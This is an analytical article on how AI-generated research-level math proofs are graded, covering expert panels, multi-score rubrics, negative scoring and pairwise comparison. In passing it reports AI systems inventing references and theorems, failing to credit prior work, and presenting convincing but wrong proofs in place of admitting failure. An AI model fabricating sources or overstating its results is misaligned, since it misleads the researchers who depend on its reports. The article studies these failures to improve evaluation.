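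Version A's failure on problem 7 would have been easy to miss. The proof uses the Euler characteristic, which for a finite shape made of corners, edges and faces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. If a symmetry swaps all these pieces in pairs, each count is even, so the Euler characteristic is even. Version A applied this rule to spaces that may be infinite, where the counting argument does not work. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, describes an infinite space that has such a symmetry and an Euler characteristic of 1. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a paper on checking proofs automatically, calls the error "highly concealed". Version A also offered a second proof, but it relied on the first.

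On problem 5, version B used an outdated definition of a central term. The experts classed the solution as a misinterpretation and didn't check its mathematics. They also said the question was ambiguous.

### The split over problem 8

Problem 8 concerns a surface built from flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with exactly four pieces meeting at every corner. The pieces are Lagrangian, a geometric condition, and the question is whether the surface can always be smoothed while keeping that condition. Version B's solution smooths the surface near each corner and then extends the smoothing along the edges.

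Five of the seven experts accepted this proof. The other two considered it incomplete because it gave too little detail about how the smoothing at the corners extends along the edges. None said the argument contained an error, but most, including some who accepted it, found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over how much vagueness "minor revisions" allows.

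Aletheia's solution to problem 8 might well have failed the Second Batch's test of whether a referee would want to see the correction. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, had found errors in other models' solutions at the same stage, where the smoothings near corners and edges have to fit together. He thought those errors could be repaired, but only with significant computation.

Before the deadline, three outside specialists in symplectic geometry had all judged the proof for problem 8 correct. DeepMind asked more people only because a mathematician inside the company had reservations. Without that colleague, the table would have listed problem 8 as a unanimous pass. Each of the other five passes rests on two to four experts, and a larger panel might have split over some of those as well. Asking for more opinions when someone has doubts is sensible, but it means that whether a verdict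 is unanimous depends partly on when the team stopped asking.

### A rival developer's panel

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had the same referees assess the OpenAI and DeepMind solutions and proofs from their own system, RMA (Research Math Agents), from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Several copies of one model, here Claude Opus 4.6, draft a proof, criticise it and revise it over five rounds. The official solutions were already public, so the team blocked websites that might contain them and used a model whose training data ended in August 2025.

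Ten mathematicians graded the proofs, with at least three assigned to each problem. They read the submissions in random order, without the systems' names. Each referee called a proof correct, inconclusive or incorrect. The team then marked a submission *correct* if every referee called it correct, *incorrect* if every referee called it incorrect, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

The table sets the panel's verdicts beside the developers' own counts. GPT-5.2R is the name that Zhao and colleagues use for the OpenAI model.

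| System | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect | No submission | Developer's own count of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8, from this panel |
| Aletheia | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2R | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | At least 6, later at least 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | None given |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | None given |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | None given |

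Aletheia's totals of five and six differ only because the votes were combined under different rules. The RMA panel's inconclusive verdict was on problem 8, which also divided DeepMind's experts. Under the unanimity rule, DeepMind's votes also give five correct and one inconclusive. Two panels recruited by competing developers therefore agreed on all six problems, which is better evidence for Aletheia's solutions than either panel alone. The verdicts may not be fully independent, though, because DeepMind's assessments had been public since February.

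OpenAI's count held up less well. The panel unanimously accepted at most three of the five solutions OpenAI still stood by, since at least two, those to problems 6 and 9, got split votes. Some of this difference also comes from the standard of unanimity, because a proof can very likely be correct and still fail to convince every referee.

RMA's own score deserves more caution. Its developers recruited the referees. They also tested variations of the system's design on the same ten problems, so RMA may suit these problems better than new ones. Hiding the names protects against open favouritism, but the OpenAI and DeepMind proofs had been online for some time, and a referee who had followed the discussion might have recognised them. Still, the panel was clearly willing to fail submissions. It unanimously rejected all 20 from the two Deep Research products, which search the web and write reports.

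The panel was also small for its workload. The six systems produced 56 submissions, and at least three referees read each one, for a total of at least 168 readings, or about 17 per mathematician. In the Second Batch, each referee wrote three or four reports. The average member of the RMA panel also had to cover about three of the ten problems, which ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra, whereas the Second Batch had separate referees for each problem. Few mathematicians specialize in three of these fields, and a referee outside their area might easily choose "inconclusive" for a step that a specialist would accept or reject at once.

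### Two meanings of "inconclusive"

The panel's middle verdict, "inconclusive", covers two situations that call for different responses. Suppose three referees all find a proof's main lemma too unclear to judge. Each votes "inconclusive", so that is the panel's verdict, and the author needs to rewrite the lemma. Now suppose two referees call a proof correct and the third calls it incorrect. The panel's verdict is again "inconclusive", although nobody found the proof unclear. At least one referee has made a mistake, and the referees could probably find out who by discussing the disputed step.

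Even the submission that argues "n² + n = n(n + 1), so it is even" could be judged "inconclusive". Two referees might supply the missing lemma themselves, while a third votes "inconclusive" because it isn't written down. The submission would then get the same verdict as one that nobody could follow.

The first version of the RMA paper gives the votes on individual problems, so readers can tell which situation applied to some submissions.

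| Submission | Voted correct | Voted inconclusive | Voted incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2R, problem 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2R, problem 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2R, problem 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Aletheia, problem 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| RMA, problem 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All five submissions ended up as "inconclusive", though none by unanimous vote, and no referee called any of them incorrect. The referees disagreed about whether the proofs were finished, much as DeepMind's experts did over problem 8. At least three of OpenAI's four inconclusive results were neither failures nor proofs that nobody understood, though the totals alone could suggest either.

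Some of the objections may not have been about correctness. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their results with a problem on which GPT-5.2R obtained a weaker bound than RMA and cited references that do not exist. Of the four problems Aletheia left unanswered, only problem 6 asks for a bound, so this must be the one. But problem 6 asks only whether some positive constant works for every network, so a proof with a weaker bound still answers it fully. The invented references are a better reason to doubt the proof, if it depends on them.

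Problem 2 is the most worrying case. Two referees judged OpenAI's solution correct and none judged it incorrect, but OpenAI now believes it is wrong. If OpenAI is right, people found an error in open discussion that two referees had missed, and a wrong proof would have passed under a majority vote. It did not pass because the verdict had to be unanimous and one referee had doubts.

Requiring unanimity makes less sense for a verdict of "incorrect". If one referee finds a real counterexample to a lemma that the proof needs, the proof fails, even if the other referees missed the problem. Under the RMA rule, the submission would still be recorded as inconclusive. A panel could avoid this by circulating specific objections before the final vote. It could also report "split" and "unclear" as separate verdicts, with no extra work for the referees.

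### Problems without a known solution

Everyone who judged a First Batch submission after February 13 could compare it with a human proof. Open problems, where mathematicians would most like help, have no such proof. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) gave 30 open problems to the system that later did best in the Second Batch. They asked every member of the mathematics department at ETH Zurich for problems, and received a few more from researchers elsewhere. GPT-5.5 Pro checked that each statement was accurate and self-contained, and the team edited unclear ones with the people who had sent them.

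ProofCouncil's solutions then went back to those people, who served as the referees. By the time of the paper, 21 had replied:

- 5 judged the solution complete and correct.
- 2 found it promising but had not finished checking it.
- 8 said that it made useful partial progress.
- 4 found no errors but little progress.
- 2 said that it solved an easier problem than the one they had asked about.

These categories suit open problems better than a choice between correct and incorrect. A researcher who has been stuck for a year may welcome a partial result, and some researchers said the output narrowed down where to look next. The Second Batch would have counted most of these eight as failures.

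The person who posed an open problem is in some ways the ideal referee for a proof of it. They know what they meant by the question, so they can tell when a proof solves an easier one. ProofCouncil's internal critic is unlikely to catch this, because it uses the same reading of the problem as the model writing the proof. Problem posers also know what has already been tried, and those who hope to publish the result have a strong reason to check it carefully. But they know that the proof comes from an AI system, they may want it to be correct, and in this study many of them worked at the same university as the developers. Usually nobody else read the proof. The exception was a problem submitted by one of the paper's authors, for which the team consulted three outside experts, who judged the results new and the argument likely to be correct.

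The replies are hard to turn into a success rate. The five complete solutions are 24% of the 21 reviewed and 17% of the 30 attempted. If all nine missing reviews were favourable, the rate would be 47%. Reviews may be missing because a researcher ignored a useless proof or because they needed months to check a promising one. The system also changed during the study. The team fixed faults and adjusted prompts between runs, partly in response to the referees' feedback, and in the last run raised the limit on rounds of revision from 10 to 200.

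Schmitt and colleagues emphasise that no reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. This is encouraging but rests on few cases. Suppose that only the seven complete or possibly complete solutions made that claim. If a fraction r of such claims were false, the chance of seeing no false ones in seven would be (1 − r)⁷, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 35%. The Second Batch gives a specific reason for doubt, because ProofCouncil's critic approved submission 8A, which the referees rejected. The referees had a human proof to consult, and a single reader without one would have found the submission harder to judge.

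### What outsiders can check

In all these cases except the open discussion, the developer chose the referees and decided what to publish about their judgments. Either choice can affect the result even when made honestly. A team will naturally ask people it knows, and it has less reason to seek another opinion when the first few are favourable.

Publishing the proofs is a better safeguard than publishing the panel's votes. OpenAI said almost nothing about its experts but released all ten attempts. Other mathematicians could therefore read the solution to problem 2, and they got the claim withdrawn within a week. DeepMind released its prompts and raw outputs, so the RMA panel could regrade the solutions. ProofCouncil's developers withheld the solutions to the 30 open problems because they belong to the researchers who supplied the problems. That is fair to the researchers, who may want to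 build on the results, but it means no outsider can confirm or refute the five successes.

An independent benchmark could not easily replace this study. First Proof takes only problems that someone has already solved. An independent panel for 30 unsolved problems, with three specialists on each as in the Second Batch, would need about 90 referees, and they would have no human proofs to help them. For many of these problems, the person who posed the problem may be the only one willing to spend weeks checking the answer.

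Such a study can therefore find individual results worth pursuing, even though it gives a poor estimate of how often the system succeeds. Journal referees, whom the developers do not choose, can check those results later. The author who submitted a problem to the study and the three outside experts have verified most of the proof and are preparing a publication.

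## Separate scores for correctness, completeness, clarity and credit

The Second Batch's four verdicts could not distinguish ProofCouncil's openly incomplete work on problem 4 from ChatGPT's invented theorem. Separate scores for each quality can, but they require more work from referees, and someone has to decide how much each quality should count.

### One flawed proof, four scores

Zhao and colleagues, whose panel of ten mathematicians graded the First Batch proofs, asked the panel for four scores as well as a verdict:

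- *Answer accuracy*, from 0 to 1: whether the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning.
- *Logical correctness*, from 0 to 5: whether every step is a valid inference and applies definitions and theorems properly.
- *Completeness*, from 0 to 5: whether the proof includes every essential step.
- *Clarity*, from 0 to 5: whether the proof is well organised and easy to follow.

Suppose the question is whether n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number n. A submission reads: "Yes. We have n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8. Therefore n³ − n is divisible by 24."

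The answer is right, so it earns 1 out of 1. The logic is weaker, because the product of two even numbers is not always divisible by 8 (for example, 2 × 6 = 12). This product is divisible by 8 only because n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4. A referee might give 3 out of 5 for logical correctness.

The submission also leaves out the reason for the remaining factor of 3, which is that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. This gap might lower the completeness score to 2 out of 5. Clarity could still earn 5, since a reader can easily follow the argument and so find both faults quickly.

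Another referee could instead count the missing remark about multiples of 4 as a gap and the jump from 8 to 24 as an invalid inference. Correctness and completeness overlap because a step without its justification is a gap and also does not follow from what is on the page. A referee who deducts marks from both scores for the same fault counts it twice. Zhao and colleagues explain what each score measures but not what separates a 3 from a 4, so referees have to interpret the middle of each scale themselves.

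None of the four scores covers credit, so the system would have received the same marks if it had copied this argument from a textbook without acknowledgement.

### What the panel's scores added

The mathematicians graded the proofs blind, with notes on each problem that stated the claim to be proved and listed common faults to check for. The table gives the average scores, including those for Agentic Researcher, an open-source research system that Zhao and colleagues tested for comparison.

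| System | Answer accuracy (0–1) | Logical correctness (0–5) | Completeness (0–5) | Clarity (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2R | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Agentic Researcher | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Completeness is 0.1 or 0.2 below logical correctness in every row, so on average the two scores gave almost the same information. Perhaps systems that make bad inferences also leave out steps, or perhaps referees who had decided a proof was wrong marked it down for everything. Averages can't settle this, because individual proofs could still have very different scores for the two qualities.

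Clarity scores differed more from correctness scores. RMA scored only 0.1 higher for clarity than for logical correctness, while the three weakest systems scored 0.7 or 0.8 higher. The panel unanimously rejected all 20 proofs from the two Deep Research products, yet these proofs averaged more than 2 out of 5 for clarity. Readers who trust a proof because it reads well would therefore overrate the correctness of the weakest systems' proofs the most.

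Three systems averaged 0.0 for answer accuracy, which is surprising because eight of the ten problems are in effect yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get all eight wrong only once in 256 tries. One of these systems was Claude, although three of the five referees called its proof for problem 10 correct and none called it incorrect. For every system except GPT-5.2R, answer accuracy equals the share of problems on which the panel unanimously accepted the proof. A likely explanation is that, despite the score's definition, referees usually gave no credit for an answer unless the proof convinced them, which would mean the score mostly repeated their verdict on the proof.

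Zhao and colleagues left Aletheia out of the table because Google DeepMind had released no solutions for four of the problems. Averaging its scores over the other six would have favored it, since the other systems' averages include proofs that a more cautious system would have withheld. But counting each missing solution as zero would have treated withholding an answer as no better than submitting nonsense.

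### Mistakes and achievements on IMProofBench

On IMProofBench, the mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the solutions and does not learn which model wrote them until afterwards. Schmitt and colleagues designed a grading form with eight checkboxes. Four are for mistakes: faulty logic, invented facts or references, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. The other four are for achievements: understanding the problem, reaching the correct conclusion, finding a key insight and producing reasoning that a mathematician could use. The grader then gives an overall score of 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress or 3 for a full solution.

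Ticking a box is easier than choosing between 3 and 4 out of 5, but a tick for faulty logic could mean one error or many. Some boxes also depend on the grader's taste. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same solutions, the graders agreed less about the boxes than about overall progress, because an idea that one mathematician finds useful may be obvious to another.

GPT-5.4 fully solved 49% of the problems, made partial progress on 42%, and made no progress on 9%. A pass-or-fail count would have grouped the partial progress with the complete failures. Graders found insights that could help an expert in about 60% of GPT-5.4's attempts. Even if those attempts included every full solution, about a tenth of all attempts must have been useful but incomplete.

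The boxes also help explain why some models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully solved 46% of the problems, close to GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved only 32%, and graders found logical errors in 40% of its responses. Other kinds of error were much less common. Across all ten models that people graded, 10% of solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept. That is a serious fault in a research assistant, because a mathematician can't just correct one line and trust the rest.

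These models improved quickly during 2025. On the subquestions, which a program marks, GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released that summer, scored 54.5% and 57.5%. GPT-5.2, released in December, scored 73.5%. In the same month, GPT-5 became the first model to solve one of the benchmark's 23 open problems. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5.4.

As the benchmark grows, not every author has time to grade every new model, so Schmitt and colleagues estimate the missing progress scores. Their method gives model m an ability θₘ, question q a difficulty b_q, and each model three thresholds τₘ,₁, τₘ,₂ and τₘ,₃, for the steps from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The probability that the model scores k on the question is proportional to

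exp( Σₛ₌₁ᵏ (θₘ − b_q − τₘ,ₛ) ).

Suppose all three thresholds are zero. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the four scores are equally likely and the estimate is 1.5. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the four scores have relative weights of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The chance of a full solution is 64%, and the estimate rises to about 2.5.

This stops a model from looking strong just because people graded it on easier questions. But it assumes that a question is equally hard for every model, after allowing for their general ability. In the Second Batch, only ProofCouncil solved problem 5, because it found an argument that the other systems missed, and these estimates could not have predicted that. They are reasonable for comparing models overall but are little help in judging any particular proof.

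Schmitt and colleagues also found that models almost never decline to answer, even on open problems, although users strongly prefer an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof. Their progress score gives models no reason to admit failure, because a wrong proof can't score below zero and might earn a point for a good idea.

### The Third Batch scored credit separately

By October 2026, First Proof had a scoring system that addressed both credit and wrong answers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of how language models handle randomly sampled conjectures, reports that several solutions in the Second Batch had attribution failures serious enough to count as plagiarism in a human's work.

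Such failures also made the verdicts harder to interpret. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists every referee's recommendation from the Second Batch. Of the 28 recommendations for minor revisions, 17 asked for better citations and only 11 for mathematical corrections.

For the Third Batch, referees gave each solution separate scores for *correctness* (whether it is right), *exposition* (whether it is clearly written) and *attribution* (whether it credits the existing work it relies on). The ten problems were again solved but unpublished, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the grading as double-blind and allows each system one attempt per problem.

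The organisers ran five systems between October 2 and 5, giving each 24 hours and no human input. Thirty referees then met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 to grade the results. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its referees' average score was at least 0.5.

| System | Main models | Correct | Submitted but not correct | No submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
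| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Anthropic supplied Siege. MerLean came from an academic team, as ProofCouncil did. Humanize was the first system in these tests built on an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

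Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved three that GPT-6 Astra alone did not, but failed on a problem about geodesic boundaries on which Astra averaged 0.67. Three referees could produce that average by all giving about two thirds, which would suggest they agree that the proof is imperfect, or by giving 1, 1 and 0, which would suggest they disagree about whether it proves anything. Both sets of scores pass the 0.5 threshold. Even a proof that one referee scored 1 and another scored 0 would pass, though not under Zhao and colleagues' unanimity rule.

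MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than the model did alone. So extra software doesn't reliably help, although with ten problems and one run each, some of the difference could be luck.

ProofCouncil's software seems to have helped, but it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. The difference comes to over $900 for each additional problem solved. First Proof raised the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

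A count of correct solutions doesn't show whether the proofs give proper credit. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but referees found the citations adequate in only four, so at least three correct proofs had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil did better, with nine correct solutions and adequate citations in seven, but at least two of its correct proofs also had inadequate citations. If a pass had required both correct mathematics and adequate citations, GPT-6 Astra could have passed on at most four problems and ProofCouncil on at most seven.

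First Proof says that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before, but their exposition is still generally weak. Even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions. Since only one of its solutions was incorrect, the referees must have considered at least two of its correct proofs badly written. This is stronger evidence for scoring clarity separately from correctness than the RMA averages are, because it shows the two scores differing on individual proofs.

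Humanize's submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The referees found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where the research group Epoch AI measured a gap of roughly four months in May 2026. That may be right, but it rests on one system, and the software around Kimi K3 could account for some of the errors. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

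### When a wrong proof costs points

First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to return nothing instead of a wrong proof. In the simplest version of such a rule, a right proof earns 1, a wrong proof earns −1 and a blank earns 0. If a proof has probability p of being right, submitting it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The expected score from submitting is above zero only when p, the chance that the proof is correct, is more than one half. A system with a 40% chance of being right should expect to lose 0.2 points by submitting. With no penalty, it would expect to gain 0.4, and even a proof with a 1% chance would be worth submitting.

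With a larger penalty, an AI needs to be more confident before submitting a proof. If a wrong proof loses c points, submitting raises the expected score only when the probability p that the proof is correct is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. A penalty of 1 seems reasonable when referees have already set aside two days and have a human proof to consult. A larger penalty would make sense for an open problem, where a wrong proof might waste weeks of a specialist's time.

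Referees in the Third Batch could give scores between −1 and 1, so the break-even point was not exactly one half. A proof with a small error might still earn some credit, which made submitting more attractive, but a correct proof might earn less than 1 if it left its referees unsure.

Siege was the only system that skipped problems. It submitted nothing for problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, and received zero for each. Under the simple rule, its three correct and two incorrect submissions would give a total of 1. MerLean solved one more problem but submitted six incorrect solutions, so its total would be −2 and the penalty would place it below Siege. ProofCouncil would have 8 points, GPT-6 Astra 4 and Humanize −10, which is lower than the zero Humanize would have received for submitting nothing.

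Siege probably benefited from its caution. Only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, and its answers to the other problems would presumably have been less reliable. But its caution is weak evidence that the penalty had any effect. Aletheia withheld doubtful answers in the First Batch, which had no penalty, to save experts' time, and Siege's developers may have had the same aim.

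Negative scoring also works only if a system can estimate how likely its proofs are to be correct. A system that is 90% confident in every proof will submit them all, whether the penalty is 1 or 3. Penalties can, however, encourage developers to improve these estimates.

For a penalty on wrong proofs to discourage guessing, people also have to pay attention to the penalised score. The headline of First Proof's press release gives the number of problems solved, and most results from earlier batches were reported the same way. A blank and a wrong proof count the same in that number, so a developer who cares only about the headline still has reason to have the system submit everything. Reporting the number of incorrect submissions next to the number of correct ones would let readers see the downside of guessing, even if they never see the scores.

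### Combining the scores

The Third Batch kept its three scores separate and counted a problem as solved based on correctness alone. A single ranking based on all the qualities requires combining their scores, and the obvious method, a weighted average, can give bad results.

Suppose a benchmark scores each quality from 0 to 1 and gives a weight of 0.30 to insight (whether the proof has the right key idea), 0.30 to validity, 0.25 to completeness and 0.15 to clarity. A submission has a clever idea, explains every step and reads beautifully, but one central inference is false. Its referees give it 0.9 for insight, 0.3 for validity, 0.9 for completeness and 1.0 for clarity. Its total is

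0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.735.

A valid proof might use a routine method, leave a few small steps to the reader and be poorly written. It would get 0.5 for insight, 1.0 for validity, 0.7 for completeness and 0.3 for clarity, for a total of 0.67. The invalid proof scores higher, although only the valid one establishes the result.

Changing the weights would not remove the problem. With the weights above, a proof that gets zero for validity could still score 0.70 overall if it were perfect in every other way. Raising the weight of validity to 0.60 would lower that maximum to 0.40. Good writing could still make up for part of a false inference in the score, even though it can't repair the proof, and a reader who wants to use the theorem gains nothing from a clear argument that fails.

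A *validity requirement* avoids this by checking validity first. For example, any proof that scores below 0.8 for validity might get a total of zero, and the weighted average would apply only to the rest. The invalid proof above then scores 0 and the valid one keeps its 0.67. The Second Batch editors similarly ruled that bad writing or citations could not bring a correct solution below minor revisions.

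The requirement makes the overall score depend heavily on one judgment. A proof with a validity score of 0.79 gets 0 overall, while one with 0.80 might get 0.9, and referees are unlikely to be that precise. The validity score also has to reflect how hard an error is to repair, or a proof could fail because of a misprint. Graders could soften the threshold by multiplying the validity score by the weighted average of the other three, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. The invalid proof then gets 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.28, and the valid one gets 1.0 × 0.53, or 0.53. This ranks the two proofs correctly without a single cutoff, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

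There is still a good case for partial credit. A researcher who has been stuck for months may care more about a new idea than about whether the submission finishes the proof. Partial credit also helps compare systems on problems that none of them can solve. All four systems got the same verdict on problem 4 of the Second Batch, but one of ProofCouncil's two referees recommended major revisions, while every referee of the other three submissions recommended rejection. A finer scale can also measure how generous a grader is. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of AI graders on university-level proofs, expresses their bias this way.

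Without partial credit, people may be tempted to count partial results as passes. *Continual Graph Memory* reports ten passes out of ten on the Second Batch for its own system, Ansatz, but one of the ten was a partial answer to problem 3, and an AI grader, not a mathematician, accepted the other nine. A separate score for completeness would have removed the need to call the partial answer either a pass or a failure.

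Partial credit can reward a wrong proof for looking nearly finished. A benchmark can limit this by giving partial credit only to submissions that state accurately what they have not proved. Suppose an honest partial result earns 0.3, a full proof earns 1 and a false claim of a full proof earns −1. If a system has a partial result and a doubtful way to complete it, and the completed proof has probability p of being correct, then claiming a full proof has an expected score of 2p − 1. The system should make that claim only if this exceeds 0.3, so p must be above 65%. If the honest partial result earned nothing, the threshold would be 50%. Under the 0.3 rule, ProofCouncil's submission to problem 4 would have earned 0.3 and ChatGPT's, which included an invented theorem, −1.

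## Comparing two proofs of the same result

A weighted average depends on someone's choice of weights. Referees can avoid that choice by reading two proofs of the same result and saying which is better overall. This is often easier than giving a score, and referees who would give different scores may still agree on which proof is better. A single comparison provides little information, so organisers need a way to combine many comparisons into a ranking.

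### From choices to a ranking

The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each proof a positive number s, its strength. The chance that proof i beats proof j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose proofs A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/(4+2), or 67%. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/(4+1), or 80%.

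In practice, organisers know the choices and have to work out the strengths. Suppose 15 referees each compare all three pairs. A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. That gives A 22 wins, B 15 and C 8. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe the standard calculation, which starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each strength with

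new sᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)],

where Wᵢ is the number of wins for proof i and nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j.

If every strength starts at 1, A's new strength is 22/(7.5 + 7.5) = 1.47, B's is 1.00 and C's is 0.53. A second round gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. The ratios settle at 4:2:1. At that point the model's expected wins are 22 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C, which match the observed wins.

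Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would mean the same thing as 4, 2 and 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the strength. With natural logarithms, a proof that is 1 point ahead of another should win 73% of the time.

The model also predicts the results for pairs that nobody compared. Without the votes on A and C, the other two pairs would still give strengths of 4 : 2 : 1 and an 80% chance that A beats C. These predictions are reliable only if a single scale can describe the referees' preferences. Suppose they prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its completeness and C to A for its brevity, each time by 10 votes to 5. Every proof then has 15 wins from 30 comparisons, so the model gives them equal strengths and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the referees split 10 to 5 on each one.

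### Choosing which pairs to compare

Ten proofs can be paired in 45 ways and a hundred in 4,950, but judges need to compare only some of these pairs. A common guideline is to collect ten comparisons per item, or 1,000 for a hundred items. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets and found that ten per item is generally enough.

Few people can judge research proofs, so it is hard to collect enough comparisons. Four submissions to a First Proof problem make only six pairs, so three referees who compared every pair would supply 18 comparisons, but the guideline is 40. For five or fewer items, Jones and Davies suggest that it may be better to ask each judge to rank them all, which seems to suit a panel of this size better.

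A comparison is more informative when the two proofs are closely matched. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison adds p(1 − p) to the precision of a proof's score, where p is the chance that the proof wins. A comparison between equally matched proofs adds 0.25, about three times the 0.08 added when one proof has a 91% chance of winning.

Adaptive methods need fewer comparisons because they use the results so far to choose the next pair. *TrueSkill*, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, estimates each item's quality, μ, and the uncertainty in that estimate, σ. After each comparison, it raises the winner's μ, lowers the loser's, and reduces the uncertainty. The changes in μ are larger if the result was unexpected. Organisers can then pair items whose estimates are close.

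In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used TrueSkill this way to test a reading tool that links a written proof to a version in Lean, so readers can try each step on their own numbers. Sixteen computer science students studied some theorems with the tool and others with a written proof and a chatbot, then described the proofs from memory. One instructor, who did not know which students had used the tool for which theorem, made 40 comparisons for each of two theorems. The instructor preferred the tool users' descriptions in 77.5% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other.

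The instructor compared students' descriptions of proofs, so the result concerns how well students understood and could explain a proof. The study had only one judge, so it also can't show whether another instructor would have made the same choices.

Using 40 comparisons instead of a full set of 64 saved less work than Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest. They put the full set at 128 because each of the 16 descriptions had 8 opponents from the other condition, but this counts every pair twice. The individual ratings were still imprecise after the 40 comparisons, with the median σ falling only from 8.33 to 5.17. The comparisons were enough to separate the two conditions, whose average ratings differed by 12.6 points (95% interval 9.1 to 16.1).

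Adaptive pairing can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Even if all the proofs are equally good, some win their first comparisons by luck. The method then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so few later comparisons test whether the gap between the two groups is real. Jones and Davies therefore recommend choosing pairs at random.

### Comparative judgement in mathematics education

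Education researchers call the method *comparative judgement* and use it for work that is hard to grade with a marking scheme. They measure its reliability in two main ways. For *split-half reliability*, they randomly divide the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices and correlate the results. They usually repeat this many times and report the average or median. *Scale separation reliability* (SSR) estimates the share of the variance in the scores that is not due to measurement error. It equals (V − E)/V, where V is the variance of the scores and E is their average squared standard error. Both measures equal 1 when reliability is perfect. Researchers have usually accepted an SSR of 0.7, but Kinnear and colleagues recommend 0.8.

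In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock had first-year mathematics students write a page explaining how limits, continuity and partial derivatives apply to an unusual function. Twenty experts (11 lecturers and 9 postgraduates) then compared pairs of scripts and chose the one that showed better conceptual understanding. The students judged each other's work the same way. The analysis covered 168 scripts and 2,797 expert judgments, excluding those of one postgraduate who made most choices in under ten seconds. The students' judgments had high reliability and agreed well with the experts'.

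The software accidentally showed students their own script 29 times, and the student preferred it every time. The scripts were anonymous, but people recognise their own work. Someone who helped build a proof-writing system might also recognise its proofs.

In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) collected 175 explanations of the word "proof", each at most 40 words long, from 130 students and 45 mathematicians. Twenty-nine research mathematicians made 1,941 comparisons of these explanations, with a scale separation reliability of 0.83 and a split-half reliability of 0.68. Ten people who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16 judged the same explanations with a split-half reliability of only 0.39. Expertise made the choices more consistent, but the two groups' scores still correlated at 0.54, so people who knew little mathematics could partly reproduce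 the experts' order, presumably from the quality of the writing.

Experts in that study typically took 10.6 seconds per judgment. Nobody can compare two 12-page research proofs that quickly, and a referee who misses an error in one of them may prefer the wrong proof. High reliability on short pieces of writing is therefore only weak evidence that comparisons of research proofs would be reliable.

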